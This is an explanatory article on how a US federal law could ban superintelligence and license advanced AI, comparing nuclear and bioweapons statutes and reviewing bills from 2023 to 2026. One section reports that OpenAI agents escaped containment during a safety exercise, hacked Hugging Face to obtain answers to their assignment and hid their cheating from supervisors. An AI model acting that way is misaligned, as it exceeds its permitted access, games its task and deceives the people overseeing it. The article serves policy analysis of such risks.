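# How a US federal licensing law banning superintelligence could be designed

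## What a statutory ban with licenses is

A statutory ban with licenses is a law that makes an activity illegal for everyone except those a government agency licenses, under conditions the agency can enforce. The United States has governed civilian nuclear reactors this way since 1954. Since 2023, members of Congress and advocacy groups have proposed similar systems for the most advanced artificial intelligence, and one bill would add a prohibition that no license could lift. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled that bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), on September 23, 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban "superintelligence" and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has issued safety rules. Developers would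 then have to submit plans before development and get the department's approval before public deployment. Congress has not passed the bill, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### How a federal regulatory statute works

Congress usually regulates a dangerous industry by passing a statute that forbids some conduct. The statute names an agency to administer it and authorizes that agency to set technical details by rule, issue licenses and inspect license holders. It also sets penalties for violations and names the court that hears challenges to the agency's decisions. An agency has only the powers Congress gives it, so it cannot require a license for an activity, however dangerous, unless Congress has authorized it to do so.

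The *Administrative Procedure Act*, a general statute, defines the basic terms for what agencies do. A rule is an agency statement of "future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, usually for a whole class of people. An order is an agency's final decision in any matter other than rulemaking, expressly including licensing. A "license" is nearly any form of permission, including permits, certificates, approvals and registrations, so a drafter gains little by choosing a softer word. The "approval" that Sanders and Casar want before deployment would be a license under the Act.

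| Instrument | Who makes it | In nuclear law | In a superintelligence statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Nobody may run a reactor without a license | Nobody may train an advanced model without a license |
| Rule | The agency, for a whole class | Safety standards for reactors of a given kind | The tests and thresholds that decide which models count as advanced |
| Order | The agency, in one case | A command to one operator to shut down a plant | A command to one developer to stop a training run |
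| License | The agency, to one applicant | Permission to build or operate one plant | Permission to train or release one model |

An agency's rule cannot go beyond the statute that authorizes it, and a license cannot permit what the statute forbids absolutely. But the agency can change a rule without going back to Congress, so drafters tend to leave fast-changing technical matters to rules. Even rulemaking may be too slow for AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how courts might respond to such regulation, Mark and Scher (2025) count how slowly bureaucracies move compared with AI progress among the largest obstacles to a licensing system.

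### "Unlawful except under license"

The model for the licensing half is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Its basic prohibition, section 2131 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, bars anyone within the United States from manufacturing, producing, transferring, acquiring, possessing, using, importing or exporting a "utilization or production facility" (broadly, a reactor, or a plant that makes plutonium or enriched uranium) "except under and in accordance with a license issued by the Commission," now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The section's only other exception covers the government's own military nuclear work.

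The word "under" requires an operator to have a license, and "in accordance with" requires the operator to follow its conditions, so a licensed operator who departs from them also breaks the statute.

This form also requires the applicant to act first, by coming forward and making a case for safety, whereas under an ordinary prohibition the government must discover the harmful conduct and prove it. Anyone who goes ahead without a license has broken the law even if nothing went wrong. Mark and Scher call this "approval regulation" and find three working examples in federal practice, in all of which the agency reviews the product well before it reaches the public. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from preclinical research through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. The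 NRC requires one permission to construct a reactor and another to operate it.

The list of verbs in a ban needs careful drafting because it determines which acts are illegal. Congress added the word "use" to section 2131 in 1956, two years after enacting it, and added "participate in the development of" to the Act's separate ban on atomic weapons only in 2004. An AI statute could leave similar gaps. If it banned only training, it would not cover a thief who copies a finished model. If it banned only public release, it would not cover a company that runs a dangerous model on its own premises.

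The NRC's regulations repeat this ban for reactors. *Requirement for license*, 10 C.F.R. 53.1101, uses almost the same words as the statute but leaves out production facilities, imports and exports. The regulation ranks below the statute. If the NRC repealed it, running a reactor without a license would still be illegal, because Congress banned it.

### Bans that no license can lift

Some federal prohibitions have no licensing route. Section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, and no agency can grant permission to do so. Congress passed the section in 1990 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

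The ban on biological weapons exempts any "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose," so a vaccine laboratory can lawfully keep a bacterium that would be illegal in a weapons workshop. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offense for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no such purpose reasonably justifies. To prove that offense, prosecutors do not have to show that the person planned to build a weapon.

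Even this ban has a permission system alongside it. Federal regulations list especially dangerous microbes and toxins as "select agents", and laboratories that hold them must register. Section 175b makes it a crime to transfer a select agent to someone the sender knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered. Registration is a license under the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition. It does not make any weapon legal, but the government can use it to track who has the raw material.

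The Atomic Energy Act puts both forms into one statute. U.S. Code section 2122 makes it unlawful for any person, inside or outside the United States, to knowingly take part in developing, making, possessing or using an atomic weapon. The government's own weapons program is again the exception, and no private company can apply to join it by showing a good safety record. Under section 2131, however, companies can and do apply for section 2133 licenses to run commercial plants. The Act thus bans atomic weapons work outright and allows related activity with a license. It is the closest precedent for what a superintelligence statute would need.

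### The technology in question

An AI model gets most of its abilities from training, in which computers work through enormous amounts of data and practice tasks and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model or train it further. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, and an agency that later revoked a license could not recall the copies.

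For this reason Mark and Scher consider requiring approval at three points: before training, before releasing weights and before offering API access. Requiring approval to publish weights raises a constitutional question that licensing reactors did not. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech and advises Congress to build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

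Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it in advance by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Compute is therefore attractive to drafters who want to require a license before training starts. It is only a proxy for a model's capability, since the same amount of compute can yield a stronger or weaker model depending on the data and methods.

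"Superintelligence" has no settled meaning. Roll Call gives the usual definition, which is AI that surpasses even artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could equal human reasoning. S. 5493 sets a lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their proposal, includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

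The difference may determine whether a ban covers a product already on the market. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman is right, a ban that begins at parity with humans may cover Astra, while a ban on AI far beyond human ability would still apply only to future systems.

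### A forbidden core and a licensed ring

A superintelligence statute would combine a ban with licensing, as the Atomic Energy Act does. Nobody could get permission to build superintelligence. Developers of advanced AI short of that point would need a license, and the statute would not cover other AI, which is most of it. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and has spoken favorably of possible medical breakthroughs.

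A law with only the ban could be enforced too late. Prosecutors can act once there is evidence of a violation, but a company that trains a model in its own data center leaves little evidence for outsiders to find. Mark and Scher observe that governments have tended to regulate after disasters, as when the Federal Aviation Administration was created after a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that with a system more capable than people, there may be no chance to respond afterwards. If they are right, there is reason to require licenses too, because the agency can see how close a developer is getting to the banned threshold if the developer must file its plans before training and report test results along the way. The agency that Sanders and Casar want would also need to know about models in order to monitor frontier systems, meaning the most advanced ones, at every stage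 and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

The nuclear comparison is weaker in one important respect. A power reactor and a bomb differ in fuel and design, which inspectors can check, and running the reactor for another month does not turn it into a bomb. Lawful and forbidden AI models may come from the same data center and the same code, and differ only in how capable they are, which the developer learns by testing during or after training. A licensee could therefore build a forbidden model in good faith, which does not happen with atomic weapons.

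The drafters also cannot rely on purpose, as the biological statute does, because Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by capability. A company that built it only to cure cancer would still violate the ban. A drafter can, however, leave a margin by also banning systems that fall short of superintelligence. S. 5493 does this by forbidding certain "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans. A wider margin covers more systems that would never have become dangerous.

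### What federal law provides now

As of December 2026, no federal statute forbids training any AI model or requires a license for it. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined whether the executive branch's existing powers could support a full system for licensing AI hardware and the creation and spread of models. Their short answer was "no", although they found several partial tools. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industry and national defense, lets the president collect information from companies, and the Biden administration used it in 2023 to demand reports on training and safety tests. Export regulations require licenses for sending some software and data abroad. Bullock and colleagues thought the government was unlikely to use the biological weapons statute to license AI, and somewhat unlikely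 to use the Atomic Energy Act without new legislation. Both statutes are still useful patterns for drafting a new law.

Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion from the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect Congress to have clearly authorized any power of great economic and political significance that an agency claims. The power to require licenses for the leading AI companies would very probably qualify.

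Meanwhile, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly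 criticizes the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models in June for relying on export controls rather than a new AI statute.

The case for a statute does not depend on wanting a ban. A company that dislikes licensing may still prefer a published requirement, with a set procedure and eventual review by a court, to a framework it cannot read.

### What a draft has to settle

The bills and model acts that have appeared since 2023 answer the same questions in different ways. A drafter has to define what nobody may build, in words that a court can apply to a system whose abilities are still growing. The drafter also has to set the licensing trigger, the measurable fact that makes a developer or a model subject to licensing. Applicants need to know what to file, how long the agency may take, and on what grounds it can refuse or revoke a license. Congress must also choose the agency,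 either by creating a new department or by adding the work to an existing one.

Drafters must also decide how the law will be enforced, including whether the agency can halt a training run or seize hardware before any hearing, how large a fine must be to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and whether the law should allow a company to be dissolved. They must specify which violations are crimes, what the defendant must have known, and when an officer is liable for what employees did. Someone will sue, so the law has to name the court, set the deadline and define how far judges may review the agency's decisions. Drafters must also decide whether to pay insiders who report violations, and whether private citizens may go to court when the agency does nothing. Finally, the law must state what event or date lifts the pause, whether anything short of a new act of Congress can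 lift the ban, and which state AI laws remain in force in the meantime.

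## The proposals in Congress and from advocacy groups, 2023 to 2026

The first proposals would have licensed AI developers without banning superintelligence. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. Four months later, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, its senior Republican, published an outline of such a law.

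### The Hawley–Blumenthal framework

The senators' September 2023 outline, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, had no statutory text for Congress to vote on. Its main proposal was an independent oversight body that would register and license companies building "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to run programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. It would also report on AI's economic effects, including those on jobs. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules because the senators worried about officials moving to and from the industry they regulated.

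The rest of the framework went beyond licensing. Victims of privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms could sue AI companies, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, does not protect AI. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that grossly violate human rights. Developers would have to disclose essential facts about their models' training data, limits, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate them. Users would be told when they were dealing with an AI system, providers would watermark deepfakes, and the public could consult a database of models and incidents. A final part would give consumers control over their personal data, restrict generative AI for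 children and let people ask for human review of consequential decisions.

Parts of the framework would reach much further than the later bills. For instance, a small company selling facial recognition software would need a license, although nobody thinks its product could become superintelligent. For the most capable models, however, the framework defined who needed a license only by the word "sophisticated", and it did not name any system that the oversight body would have to refuse to license.

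### Model acts and ControlAI's forbidden capabilities

In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model act built around permits, and in 2025 it published another. Model acts are draft laws that advocates offer to legislators, so neither had a sponsor or a bill number.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, combined licensing with prohibitions. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* has no date, but it cites the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 and proposes a new name for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department itself renamed in June 2025. The plan would turn that institute into an independent agency with commissioners from both parties, much like the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency would issue three licenses:

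- A training license for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The applicant would have to submit a plan for managing risks, including a procedure for shutting the system down.
- A compute license for cloud providers and data centers that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- An application license for developers who build on a licensed model. They would have to declare its purpose and sector, and would get automatic approval if the product closely resembled one already licensed.

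Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would cross the training threshold of 10²⁵ operations in under twelve days. About a hundred such chips would reach the much lower compute threshold, but they would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A license at that level would therefore do little to stop a single large training run in one small data center. The agency would learn who holds the chips and who rents them, which matters if a developer spreads a run across many sites, but the license would also cover many operators with no interest in frontier AI.

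ControlAI would also prohibit four things outright, even in models below the thresholds. It would ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its designated environment, or improves or develops other AI systems. It would also ban "unbounded" systems, whose capabilities the developer cannot bound with a convincing safety case. As worded, this last ban allows a system only if a safety case *cannot* be made, an error that would be serious in a statute.

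Extending the bans below the licensing thresholds closes a loophole, since better methods might produce a forbidden capability with less compute. But violations there would be hard to detect, because an agency that learns about models mainly from license applications would know least about the developers who do not have to apply.

### Mandatory testing in S. 2938

Two years after their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a narrower bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would require every developer of an advanced system to take part in an evaluation program, but it would not create a license. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up the program. On request, developers would have to hand over a system's code, training data, weights and details of its design and training. Nobody could deploy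 an advanced system commercially without meeting these duties, and each day of violation would carry a penalty of at least $1 million.

The program would offer classified testing, with red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as skilled as sophisticated real attackers. Each participant would get a formal report on the risks the testers found. The bill sets no standard that a system must meet, and it would give the Energy Department no power to block a release by a developer that had cooperated, even if the model did badly on every test.

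Hawley's bill, S. 2938, leaves licensing as something Congress might choose later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight based on the test results, with recommendations on standards, certification, licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The program would also have to develop options, including nationalization, for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

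*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) gives one author's favorable view of the bill. The post appeared on the technical governance site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of human extinction from AI. The author likes the requirement that developers disclose information before deployment, the attention to loss of control and to systems that scheme against their operators, and the inclusion of nationalization as an option. The author also thinks that even a small burden on developers would set a useful precedent, and that a government with its own testing program would have more credibility in talks with other countries.

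The same post identifies two gaps in S. 2938. The bill does not require a plan to prevent superintelligence outside the United States. It also requires no disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally, because it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The second gap matters more for a statute meant to stop superintelligence, since a company could use a dangerous model in its own research for months without breaking the law.

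### Audits instead of licenses

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a rival design. It was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes it as a bargain. Obernolte, who had long wanted Congress to override state AI laws, got a three-year override of state laws on AI development. Trahan got federal oversight of frontier developers. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had prompted her to support the bill.

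The draft had 45 sections on subjects ranging from school curricula to liquid cooling, but its core was transparency and auditing. Frontier developers would publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular review by independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that the government licenses. Bullock argues that the government should license them because, when developers pay their own auditors and few rules apply, auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A federal agency with the power to write rules can set conflict-of-interest standards and revoke an auditor's license.

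Bullock also gave a reason to start with a modest law. If AI becomes a grave national security problem within ten years, or even two, the federal government will probably have to regulate it, and an agency cannot build the expertise it needs in a few months. On this view, an auditing law prepares for licensing even if it does little to reduce risk at first. Bullock nonetheless judged the draft harmful as written because it would override too many state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

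Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would sort developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A "large" developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need an IVO.

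The IVO would report to the developer and the Commerce Department simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it had responded or would respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its "catastrophic risk", the risk of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. A very useful model could therefore pass with a risk that a regulator concerned only with safety would reject.

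Bullock had objected that the June draft left unclear what would happen if a developer's precautions were inadequate. The July bill addresses only part of that objection. It would set fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, withholding access or missing a report, but it has no penalty specifically for ignoring the IVO's advice. The government's main power to stop a developer is an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

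The bill would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. This requirement resembles a license, and the Administrative Procedure Act counts registration as a form of license, but it would not include any test of safety. The developer would supply its names, addresses, owners and contacts and pay a fee. The bill gives officials no ground to reject a complete and truthful filing because the model is dangerous.

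### The ban and the state of the bills

ControlAI proposed banning superintelligence before Sanders and Casar put the ban into a bill, S. 5493, in September 2026. The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and dissolution for companies.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns emergency shutdowns, was circulating by early September. S. 5616, which is relevant to which agency would house the licensing system, has a higher number than S. 5493. Congress has enacted neither.

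| Proposal | Agency | Trigger | Ban or license | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | New independent body | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models and high-risk uses | License | Lawsuits and agency enforcement, with no amounts set | Outline only |
| ControlAI's plan | Independent AI Security Institute | 10²⁵ FLOP for training; 10¹⁷ operations a second for data centers | Both | Shutdown orders; no fines specified | Advocacy proposal |
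| S. 2938, 2025 | Department of Energy | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Neither; no deployment without taking part in testing | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 29, 2025; referred to Senate Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), 2026 | Department of Commerce | More than 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending | License for certain auditors; registration for large developers | Generally up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an emergency order | Introduced July 23, 2026; not enacted |
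| S. 5493, 2026 | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Superintelligence or a precursor characteristic; advanced AI for the pause | Both | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution | Introduced September 2026; not enacted |

The audit approach has broader political support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors for the FRONTIER Act, from both parties. In June, the House Science Committee had already approved a separate Obernolte bill that would put the Commerce Department's existing AI center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). However, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 17.

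The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### Who supports S. 5493 and who opposes it

Sanders and Casar base much of their case on AI companies' own promises. Their September 3 announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), notes that Meta and OpenAI pledged in 2025 to halt development if they could not operate their technology safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors argue that the companies have done nothing meaningful to honor these pledges, even after admitting that their systems had escaped control and hacked other companies. Roll Call reported that Casar, responding to those who would rely on voluntary commitments, said no other industry works that way.

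Cappelletti reported endorsements from current employees of AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking personally, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the present course. These endorsements do not commit the employers to anything. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives in Congress want the ban to become an issue in the next presidential race and consider it a top priority for potential Democratic candidates. Sanders wants candidates to start talking about it now.

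President Trump treats superintelligence as a race that the United States has to win. At the United Nations in the week Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, he repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar acknowledged the technology industry's related objection that the United States should not impose a pause on its own companies without an international agreement. S. 5493 would direct the new department to seek such an agreement with the State Department's help, but the domestic pause would not depend on other countries signing it.

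Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical discoveries, higher productivity and lower prices (ITIF 2026). This argument is stronger against the pause than against the ban on superintelligence. A pause would hold back advanced systems that might have produced these benefits safely, whereas the sponsors want to ban superintelligence because, they say, nobody knows how to control it.

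The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that might have been expected to back the bill, also withheld its support. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes a more specific criticism in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill's first precursor characteristic is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI." If the sponsors are right about the models, their bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have. Supporters might welcome that result, but it is hard to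 reconcile with presenting the ban as a precaution against something nobody has built.

### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar proposed starting with a smaller bill against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. He posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. In an interview released on November 11, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against RSI should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes.

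Casar spoke of restraining RSI "until we have better control on the situation", which sounds more like a pause than a standing ban. A bill covering only RSI would avoid two of the disputes over S. 5493 because it would not need a new cabinet department or a definition of superintelligence, but it would still have to define RSI. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, but Reason found that the bill uses the term only once and does not define it. METR's estimate shows why the wording would matter. If AI tools already account for most of the speed-up at a leading company, a ban on all AI assistance in AI research would stop current work there, while a ban on fully autonomous improvement might allow most of that work to continue.

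## What the statute would forbid outright

S. 5493 would outright ban both superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The ban on precursors would matter sooner, because a system could show one of these traits long before it outperformed people in general. The leading companies' current models may already show several of them.

### The definition of superintelligence

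Under the summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3, 2026, a system would count as superintelligence if it met either of two tests. The first covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities equal to or better than those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers a system capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government.

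The sponsors seem to have raised the human-performance threshold by the time they introduced the bill three weeks later. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, cites a definition in the bill text that requires a system to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti likewise describes a system that exceeds human ability. A prosecutor would now have to show that a model like OpenAI's Astra was better than people at most things, not just as good.

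Neither wording specifies which people a model should be compared with, or on which tasks. Suppose a model beats the average adult at 70 of 100 kinds of mental work, and specialists at 30. It exceeds human performance in "most" domains if the average adult is the standard, but not if specialists are. The choice of tasks matters as much, since a list with 40 kinds of mathematics and coding would give a different result from one with 40 kinds of negotiation and teaching.

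According to Congress Docket, a website that summarizes legislation, the definition of superintelligence in Hawley's testing bill, S. 2938, refers to long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. Requiring autonomy would be useful because it would exclude a system that answers exam questions brilliantly but cannot run a project for a week. It would also let testers measure how long a system can work on its own.

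Nobody can safely run the takeover test. An inspector could only infer the result from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers or evading shutdown, and the list of precursors already covers several of those. "Undermining" the government is also a far lower threshold than disempowering humanity, since a model might do it with an effective disinformation campaign without threatening the species.

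The words "can easily be modified" close a loophole. Without them, a developer could train a model to refuse certain tasks, pass the government's tests and then remove the refusals. But how easily a model can be modified depends on the state of the art. If an outside researcher published a cheap method for making models much more capable, a lawful model could suddenly count as superintelligence, although its developer had done nothing. Developers who publish weights would be the most exposed, since anyone can modify their models. A drafter could address this by counting only modifications below a set cost and time.

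### The six precursor characteristics

The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason. Published accounts of the bill identify five of them, and a statement from Sanders's office suggests the sixth:

- the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development;
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
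- the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning to help people do it better than they could alone;
- the ability to deceive humans;
- the ability to modify its own functions;
- probably, the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

Roll Call reported the traits concerning weapons, deception and self-modification. The trait concerning shutdown is inferred from the September 3 statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, that the ban would cover systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands."

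The statute should make clear whether the six traits are the complete definition of what "could lead to" superintelligence or only examples. With a complete list, a developer at least knows what to test for. If the traits are only examples, a prosecutor could argue that a seventh, such as long-term memory or skill at planning, could also lead to superintelligence. Drafters usually settle this by writing "means" to close a list or "includes" to leave it open, and a law with long prison terms should use "means".

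### The forbidden acts

Under S. 5493, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy, internally or externally, a system with even one precursor characteristic. The ban would cover both a thief who copies a finished model and a company that uses one only in its own laboratory. Stan describes the ban on superintelligence itself more narrowly, as a ban on building or deploying it. This difference would rarely matter, since almost any superintelligent system would also have a precursor characteristic.

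The ban on possession needs exceptions. Someone has to hold a dangerous model while testing it, and cloud companies store files for customers without knowing what is in them. Under Sanders and Casar's summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence, so somebody must be allowed to keep the system until that work is finished. The simplest fix is a short safe harbor for a developer who reports a forbidden trait, stops using the model and follows the department's instructions. Without it, a developer who discovers the trait has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it would mean admitting a violation.

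A ban on possession would also cover models that already exist. Congress could not punish a company for having trained a model before the ban took effect, but it could punish the company for keeping the model afterwards. It could also punish anyone who kept a downloaded open-weight model with a listed trait.

"Fund" has the least certain scope of the verbs. It clearly covers an investor who pays for a training run. It might also cover a bank that lends to a large technology company for general purposes, a pension fund that buys the company's new shares, or a customer whose subscription helps pay for the next model. A drafter could limit the term to people who provide money knowing that the recipient will spend it on a forbidden system.

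### Today's models under the ban

There is strong evidence that current models have the research trait. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, cites an Anthropic report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

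The evidence on hacking is at least as good. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), published by the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework, in one of its models. That does not establish that the model has those capabilities, but OpenAI's agents have also carried out an actual attack. Axios reported that more than a thousand of them escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. There was evidence of deception too, since the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

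Two of the traits would cover far weaker systems if a court read them literally. Any chatbot that can write a convincing false excuse has the capacity to deceive humans, and so does a poker program that bluffs. An AI agent that saves notes to itself and follows them the next day has arguably modified its own functions. The sponsors presumably don't intend to ban such systems, but the bill as described forbids the capacity itself, whether or not anyone has used it to do harm.

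Testing for the weapons trait requires a baseline for "uplift." A model that explains undergraduate chemistry helps a novice but might teach an experienced weapons chemist nothing. Testers could measure uplift by giving the same task to two groups, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and comparing their results. The statute would have to specify who is in the groups and how large a difference is too large.

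### The objection that the bill outlaws present models

Reason's argument relies on the sponsors' own statements that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so it does not need any of this evidence. Reason concedes that people could dispute whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a company could not safely ignore the problem until a court resolved it.

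The trait is the ability to automate "the process" of AI research, and a defendant could argue that this means the whole process, from choosing a question to checking the result. A system that does 26% of a company's research under supervision has not automated it in that sense. Courts also give press releases little weight when they interpret statutes. This defense is reasonable, but it only answers the word "automate". If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, as METR's estimate suggests, a prosecutor could rely on "greatly accelerate" instead.

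Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The federal bans on unlicensed reactors and atomic weapons also apply before any harm occurs.

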